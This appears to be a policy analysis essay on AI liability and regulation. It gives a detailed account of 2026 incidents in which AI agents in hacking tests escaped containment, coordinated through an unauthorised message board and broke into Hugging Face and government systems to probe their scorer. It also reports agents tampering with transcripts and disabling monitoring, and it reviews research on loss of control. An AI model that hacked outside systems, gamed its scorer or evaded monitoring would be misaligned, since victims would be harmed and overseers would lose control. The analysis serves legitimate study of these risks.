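The argument from competition is much stronger against rules that slow development than against rules that require tests before release. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every two months and must wait a month for outside testing before each release. It can train the next model while it waits, so its products always reach the market one month late, but the delay does not grow. Even a fixed delay could matter in a crisis. If a rule instead stopped training for a month each time, the developer would take three months per model rather than two, and a rival that trained without interruption would gain on it with every generation.

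Testing would also have to be quick, because the time between generations of models is "measured in weeks", according to David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team. An agency that needed six months to review a model would hold up products for no good reason, as Thierer might predict. But Robinson argues that the companies will soon face serious safety problems, and in Broadband Breakfast's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026) he calls the accord "no substitute for hard law". Lawsuits are even slower than regulators and often take years.

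### Lawsuits and an agent that nobody told to do harm

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to get the best possible score on a test, and the agent breaks into another firm's server to find the answers. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, but the company didn't intend the break-in and a court cannot try the agent. According to Stanciuc, the law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

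The victim might still win damages. Ohm told the senators that the common law has adapted to new technologies for centuries, which supports the administration's view that existing law can do a lot. But he also urged Congress to pass a new law making AI developers strictly liable, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness. The European Union has already reformed its law in this direction, and its strict product-liability rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

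Sacks's argument that the market punishes unreliable models has a similar gap. Customers can leave a developer whose agent damages their work, but Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents, was not their customer. Lawsuits are supposed to deal with such harms, so the argument against new rules depends on liability law working well where it is least certain to apply.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that companies should be liable but denies that this is an argument against regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) calls liability pointless without rules suited to AI. That goes too far, since people sued careless manufacturers long before there were safety agencies. But liability and regulation work better together. A court can judge a company's conduct against a published standard, and a lawsuit can uncover failures that inspectors missed.

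### Dissent among Republicans

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing on 30 September, the day after the White House lunch. Like Sacks, he has little patience with companies that warn of disaster while seeking relief from competition law, but he wants Congress to act. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his plan to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to make clear that criminal hacking law applies to both. He said the people who made an agent should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room.

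Most of the other Republicans at the hearing took positions closer to the president's. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the need to keep up with China. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, saw growing agreement that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whose main concern is loss of control, asked for mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, whereas the accord lets companies choose their own tests.

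Republican leaders in Congress may be moving towards new rules too. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz had begun negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar before the election. The bill would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe, and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court.

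## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show

The lawsuits and hearings of autumn 2026 followed a series of incidents in which AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems during training or tests. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and the companies running them often found out late. People who fear losing control of AI and people who want companies to answer for their products both cite these incidents as evidence for their views.

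### The Hugging Face intrusion

In early July OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. An agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, so it switches off the filters that normally stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

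OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July some of them got around both restrictions, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They obtained credentials for its internal systems and copied some private code and data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests. OpenAI (2026) later said the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services.

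Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but still didn't know whose agents they were. It had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an openly published model instead.

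On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about strange activity on OpenAI's own network led its staff to discover what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began leaving one another messages in May, and late that month an internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but, according to the company's technical report, advised that the run then under way did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents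 were in contact again a day later.

After the intrusion, OpenAI locked away the prototype, paused some of its training and brought in outside investigators. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. The first serious legal threat came on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

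He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint cites more than 80 occasions when OpenAI has acknowledged that agents got out of its control in tests. If the court found that each entity committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends each day searching its records for similar incidents. A different way of counting violations could produce a far larger sum, and the order to change its practices could cost OpenAI more than any penalty. No court has tested the allegations yet.

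### Medicare and the other breaches

On 18 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, an unreleased OpenAI model got into an Australian government portal and read non-public statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model saw no personal health records. The company discovered the breach in August while reviewing past training incidents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly listed address.

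Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September, and on 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. The government may also have been slow to respond, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

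| Victim | Breach | Who noticed first | When OpenAI told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July |
| New South Wales government | Around the start of October | OpenAI | Within 48 hours |

The New South Wales case suggests that pressure can shorten the delay. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI now notifies victims even when it doesn't fully understand what happened, and monitors models in real time during training. He said the company would support mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering.

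Parliament made OpenAI explain itself and answer questions, which are two parts of accountability in Bovens's sense. The third is consequences, which so far have been embarrassment, a task force and a government review of whether OpenAI broke Australian law. A company that faces only these has some reason to delay disclosing an incident in case no one finds out about it.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Its spokesman called the California lawsuit unfair, saying that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. Anthropic's record partly supports him. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious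 software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. The fake police tip that annoyed the Super Intelligence Force in October was also an Anthropic incident. But Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website.

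### Misalignment or negligence

One can read these events as misalignment, in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions, and also as negligence, in which companies ran dangerous tests without adequate safeguards and told the victims late.

The best evidence for misalignment is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The test's instructions limited the agents to one specified weakness. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

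The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the automated scorer that would grade their work. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found another way to produce the right codes, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so nothing they found would have improved their scores. This is an elaborate case of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

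The agents also influenced one another. One held back because attacking Hugging Face would do unauthorised harm, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

That percentage describes only agents that had found the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never took part. A few found the board and refused to join, some calling the activity unethical. The investigators also did not report any wish among the agents to harm people or gain power for its own sake. Even so, one investigator, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last one people will get.

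Bonta attributes the same events to negligence, calling the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). Much of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI's own account, which Axios summarises as a failure to act on several warning signs (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

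OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, since it couldn't measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do it. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor can watch an agent without blocking its work. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company now says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software.

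The late notices to victims are also evidence only of negligence, since no AI system decided when OpenAI should notify Canberra. California also says OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI "thwarted" the attorney general's investigation. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has engaged constructively with his office.

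Other facts fit both readings. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, and these qualities became dangerous when the agents applied them to impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have encouraged more of it. The agents did something OpenAI didn't want, but OpenAI had chosen the training and the tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

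The two readings are compatible. If a dog bites a visitor against its owner's wishes because the owner left the gate open, it is reasonable to hold the owner responsible and also to worry about the dog, especially if it is still growing.

The independent evidence about the agents is better than that about the company. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to seven questions about the agents and the test, and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training or how well the company responded. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise.

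The evidence about the agents also has limits. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on other AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying but could not rule that out.

### Whether better safeguards would be enough

If ordinary precautions can prevent such incidents, making companies take them may be most of the solution. The 100-fold reduction is encouraging, but a small rate can still matter when a company runs enough agents. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Those seven might never have found one another, and a monitor might have caught them all. But one capable agent can do harm alone, and companies will probably run many more agents.

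Monitoring also has to keep working as models improve. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed an interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and that about 7% succeeded in small tests. In every case METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and showed no sign of trying to fool people. But a technique that fools a scorer might also fool a human investigator. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and in November that more capable models are harder to supervise.

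On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in training got out and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint says the company detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours because nothing stopped it automatically. In August OpenAI had said that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause an activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that category, OpenAI missed its own deadline by an hour and a half. The incident supports the worry about technical control, because the agent escaped, and also the complaint about the company, because the run continued for so long after it was detected.

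### How close this came to loss of control

California calls all of these events loss-of-control incidents. None of them meets the Safety Report's definition, because people regained control without extreme cost. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like a deviation, the mildest of the three bands on Apollo Research's scale.

Bengio and colleagues' three conditions help show what was missing. The agents had considerable hacking ability, and OpenAI's weak containment gave them access. They were willing to break rules to pass a test, but they showed no sustained effort to escape human control. Their capabilities also had clear gaps. Hugging Face caught them within days, they sometimes sabotaged one another's work, and they misunderstood the scorer they were trying to deceive.

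The summer's events strengthen Bengio and colleagues' February finding of early signs of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, especially for evading restrictions. But the events don't refute their view that these capabilities still fell short of what loss of control would take. The events also provide little evidence about how likely permanent loss of control is, which experts disagreed about before the incidents and still do.

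Evidence from laboratory research is similarly mixed. In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) called the risk "weakly plausible" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. This phrase grades the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to replicate without help. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property and would apply outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

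A study with a serious flaw on any of the three questions counts as speculative. A study rated mostly "caution" can make a property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on its findings. For example, a study in which a model lies to its employer in an invented office scenario might be a sound test of deception but deserve caution on the other two questions, because it covers one kind of lie in one artificial setting. It would then count as weak evidence for the property.

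Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible, including deception and reward hacking. They called autonomous replication speculative because the two studies of it conflicted. They rated situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, weakly implausible, but more generous scoring could have reversed that result. No study scored high on how well it would apply to the real world. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous behaviours ever will, since a fully realistic escape test would require giving an AI a real chance to escape.

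The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the ones that caused the 2026 incidents. It also leaves out gradual loss of control through over-reliance on AI and does not model how several properties might combine. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. Their cautious conclusion is more credible because of this, and because three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the 2023 pause.

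They advise regulators neither to dismiss loss of control nor to divert resources to it from risks with stronger evidence. They also warn against demanding the same standard of evidence for every risk. Regulators can count the people harmed by a faulty benefits system, but nobody can collect a sample of permanent losses of control. A regulator that always followed the best evidence would tend to neglect dangers that are hard to observe until it is too late.

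The Hugging Face intrusion partly fills the gap that Uuk and colleagues found, because it happened to a real company, not in a scenario that researchers invented. It is good evidence that reward hacking can cause harm outside a laboratory, but much weaker evidence about situational awareness. The agents reasoned a great deal about the test, but their instructions had told them about it, and what they worked out about the scorer was partly wrong.

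### Predicting loss of control before it happens

In November, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how close a model is to the conditions for loss of control in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They use 29 tasks to score each model for misaligned motive, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring, then multiply the three scores, so a model needs all three to get a high result. A model that scores 0.5 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.5 for evasion gets 0.2. Cutting its evasion score to 0.1 reduces the result to 0.04, even though its capability is unchanged.

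They then put 13 models through 400 simulated cases that tested for behavior such as hiding a secondary goal or joining other AI systems to get around a restriction. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a monitor missed it. The overall scores correlated at 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Capability alone didn't explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, for example, but Gemini failed more often.

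This is promising, but 13 models is a small sample. A standard calculation gives a range of about 0.54 to 0.95 for the true correlation, and it assumes the models are independent, though five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. When Huang and colleagues compared individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. They also built the scenarios from the same 13 aspects of behaviour that make up the score, so some agreement was to be expected. The study shows that simple tests can predict failures in more elaborate ones, but nobody yet knows whether they predict failures in the real world.

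The framework is still useful for understanding the Hugging Face incident, because it can account for both misalignment and negligence. OpenAI's agents had a harmful motive, in the narrow sense that they would attack someone else's systems to pass a test, and they had the capability to do it. OpenAI hadn't switched on the monitor that would have caught them, so they hardly needed to evade monitoring and in effect had the highest possible score for evasion.

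### Evidence that could change minds

Someone who blames the companies should worry more about loss of control if similar incidents continue despite good safeguards. The clearest evidence would be agents repeatedly getting past working monitors, resisting shutdown or continuing to pursue a goal after the task was over. The events of 20 September are slight evidence for this worry, but the agent involved was detected.

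Someone who blames misalignment should become less worried if companies fix their tests and incidents become rare even as models improve. Knowing how many runs the known incidents came from would help. Eighty incidents would be one in every 125 runs if there were ten thousand runs, but fewer than one in a million if there were a hundred million. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, so it could publish incident rates from before and after its new safeguards. A falling rate would be reassuring only if the monitors could still detect the failures.

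If internal documents in California's case show that managers understood the warnings in May and June and carried on anyway, the charge of negligence would be much stronger. They would not show that a careful company could have kept the same model under control.

METR has called for independent investigations that go further than its own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants them to establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the causes. Such an investigation could take months and would need access to the models. METR could not question the prototype behind most of the attack because OpenAI had locked it away. That was a sensible precaution, but it means only OpenAI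 can decide whether anyone runs the most informative experiments.

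## Whether attention to loss of control displaces present concerns

Critics who accept the distraction hypothesis think warnings about extinction have already diverted resources in the way Uuk and colleagues advised against. The worry is older than ChatGPT. In 2022, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract the public from more pressing issues. In June 2023, the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes to dispute it.

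The hypothesis combines four claims:

- People worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction.
- Researchers work on loss of control who would otherwise have worked on present harms.
- Funders give money to work on loss of control that they would otherwise have given to work on present harms.
- Lawmakers spend time on loss of control that they would otherwise have spent on present harms.

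Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, voters might care about biased algorithms as much as ever even if foundations stopped funding research on them.

All four claims are hard to test because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose foundations give $10 million a year to groups that investigate biased algorithms, and after many warnings about extinction they give $12 million. If they would otherwise have given $15 million, the warnings displaced $3 million, even though funding rose. If they would otherwise have kept giving $10 million, the warnings brought in an extra $2 million.

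### What extinction headlines do to public concern

Only the claim about public concern has had a direct experimental test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

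Three of the four groups read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

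The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study, and by 0.25 points in the third. If they also distracted people, those who read them should have given lower ratings to immediate harms. They mostly didn't:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
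|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the chance of getting a result at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 seriously. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had no effect, about three P-values would fall below 0.05 by luck. The adjusted values allow for the number of tests.

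Six of the seven effects are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In that study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, which is the best evidence for distraction in the experiments.

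The larger third study did not reproduce this fall. A rough calculation from its published figures gives a range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the true effect, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. Chance may not fully explain the difference. All the British participants were in the second study, which asked each person to rate one statement of each kind, whereas people in the third study rated all of them. Still, a distraction effect that depends on such details is too fragile to support the general claim.

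People in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. This held in all the groups, including the one that had just read about extinction.

These experiments have limits. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, balanced for gender and ideology, and they answered soon after reading five headlines. Years of news coverage might affect people differently. Participants could also rate every risk a ten, so the ratings can't show what people would give up if they had to choose, as a minister with a fixed budget must. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones, which is a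 more careful claim than the one in the paper's title.

### Which warnings make people act

A newer study did force people to choose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, and so saw each message about three times on average.

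Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, with weapons of mass destruction in the middle. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was worst or second-worst among most groups of respondents. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth of the six themes.

The test used only three messages per theme, and one about mental health, in which a user says that an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down its theme's average. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the test shows only which messages people chose, not why they chose them.

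If warnings about extinction motivate so few people, they probably don't displace much public concern about jobs. They might still displace news coverage of jobs, since a story can make the front page without persuading many readers to write to a senator.

Other surveys give a similar picture. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% were worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that year found that 71% of Americans feared that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. Across various polls, concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60%, while some show growing concern about job losses and deepfakes. People still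 worried about their jobs after two years of prominent warnings about extinction, though nobody knows how worried they would have been without the warnings.

AI of any kind ranks low when people compare it with other problems. Respondents in the five countries put it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In earlier surveys described by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI when asked an open question about risks. If warnings about extinction take public attention from anything, they could as easily take it from climate change as from biased algorithms. All these surveys came before the agent incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's views.

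Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations and say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. But they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, hoping this will create demand for rules that also reduce the most severe risks. If campaigners take this advice, people who fear extinction will be paying to publicise present harms, the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

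### Two research communities with few links

The idea that researchers divide into two camps has better support. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses "safety" for work on topics such as deceptive models, robustness and existential risk, and "ethics" for work on topics such as bias, accountability and privacy. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else.

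This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors in the same way and linked those who had written papers together. Of these links, 83.1% joined authors from the same community.

Researchers can also be connected indirectly. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ana is two steps from Chloe. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five steps. When Roytburg and Miller kept the map but shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5%, so the two communities are further apart than they would be by chance.

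The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest routes between the communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links that stayed within one community rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. If some of these authors left the field or retired, the communities would have even less contact.

But other numbers in the paper make the gap look smaller. With the labels shuffled, the top 1% of authors were still on 52.9% of the routes, so most of this dependence is a normal feature of research networks, in which a few prolific people have many of the connections. Only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, so an ethics researcher was slightly better connected to safety researchers than to others in ethics. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched terms from both lists, so many of them evidently work on subjects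 that both communities study.

Even if AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together, this doesn't show that safety is displacing ethics, since both fields could be growing. To show displacement, one would have to find people whom co-authorship data can't identify: researchers who left ethics for safety, or students who would have chosen ethics if safety had offered fewer jobs.

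The nearly equal numbers of papers are weak evidence against displacement because they depend on which conferences Roytburg and Miller chose. Two conferences on ethics, fairness and accountability supplied 1,349 of the papers, while one on secure and trustworthy machine learning supplied 112. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and companies' technical reports, where much safety research appears. They mention the distraction argument as one possible reason for the divide and decline to say whether it is correct.

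### An agenda that covers both

If attention to loss of control were displacing other subjects, the research plans of people who worry about it would probably show it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) is one such plan, set out in July after a meeting in Singapore. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, and the steering committee included Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who have all warned about existential risk.

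Their report gives loss of control a prominent place, with a section of about one page on assessing the risk and a chapter of about four pages on controlling AI systems. They say that models' ability to undermine oversight is now a major practical problem for safety testing, as well as an early warning of loss of control.

The report's section on downstream impacts, the effects of AI on people and society after release, is about twice as long as its section on assessing loss-of-control risk. A new chapter of about six pages on societal resilience covers incident response and other ways to prepare for failures and misuse. Casper and colleagues sort their priorities by policy area, and the areas include child safety and mental health as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They want trials of AI's effects on mental health with a gradual release, as for a new medicine.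 They think the science on child abuse images is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it.

Casper and colleagues also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms make developers use them. People who put accountability first have been saying much the same thing.

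The agenda doesn't show how much money or staff each subject will receive, and it covers some present harms better than others. No chapter or section heading mentions discrimination, which has been central to AI ethics for a decade. A researcher who studies biased hiring software could reasonably say that the safety agenda has grown to include some present harms but not the ones she studies.

### Where the money comes from

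AlgorithmWatch's $336 million is the most specific figure in the argument about money. Loi and colleagues took it from an overview of AI safety funding on the forum LessWrong. It is roughly the total Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety since 2017. In 2023, the foundation spent about $46 million.

Loi and colleagues' description of the money as funding for alignment-focused safety research is too narrow. Open Philanthropy's list of grants for potential risks from advanced AI includes $461,069 for an organisation that runs a fellowship in European technology policy, and a grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for research on AI's trends and impacts. The figure is therefore about right as a total for AI safety, but it overstates what alignment research received.

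A total also doesn't show how the money would otherwise have been spent. Open Philanthropy gave away $2.8 billion over the period, about 12% of it for AI safety. The foundation also funds global health, farm animal welfare and protection against pandemics. If it hadn't funded AI safety, it might have bought more malaria nets. Its AI safety grants took money from groups that investigate biased algorithms only if it would otherwise have funded those groups.

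More money has gone into safety since then. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025 with over £15 million, and had raised the total to £27 million when it announced the first 60 grants. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI, a safety organisation, received commitments of over $30 million during 2025 from funders including Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Some of the British fund's backers, such as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, might otherwise have spent the money on their own products rather than on research into present harms. The case for displacement is stronger for the British government's share, because the government could have paid for research on discrimination instead.

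Funding for work on present harms didn't collapse after the warnings of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's funding for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms and related public interests. They set no timetable, but spread over five years the money would come to about $40 million a year, close to what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

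This is weak evidence against displacement. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on these before the statement came out. The two recipients are among the best-known groups in the field, and smaller groups may have done worse. Funding might also have grown faster without the warnings.

Displacement may be more likely inside AI companies, where a safety team has a limited budget and a researcher who studies scheming models has less time to study models that flatter vulnerable users. Loi and colleagues claim that research on long-term existential risk takes up a substantial part of alignment funding, leaving some immediate risks neglected. They cite the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising on 29 August 2025, among which they saw many openings for work on speculative scenarios and fewer for research on societal impacts. But vacancies on one day don't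 show how many people a company employs on each topic or how much it spends. A company might have no vacancies for work on societal impacts because it had just filled them. The companies could answer the question by publishing their safety spending by topic.

### What lawmakers spend their time on

Legislators have limited time for AI because they must also deal with wars and budgets. Loi and colleagues argue that this time shifted toward loss of control. They cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship programme that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. In 2023, Heinrich was one of four senators who led the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of private meetings with experts.

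The placement gave the funder's ideas a good chance of being heard, and voters might fairly object to a private foundation paying for it. But the placement doesn't show that Heinrich neglected anything. One of the nine forums was about alignment and doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with workers, elections, privacy and copyright.

Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a better example of displacement. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British government said that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with the wider harms. That was a reasonable division of work if those processes were active, but discrimination got at most a quarter of the discussion of risks. The Paris summit of 2025 turned away from existential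 risk.

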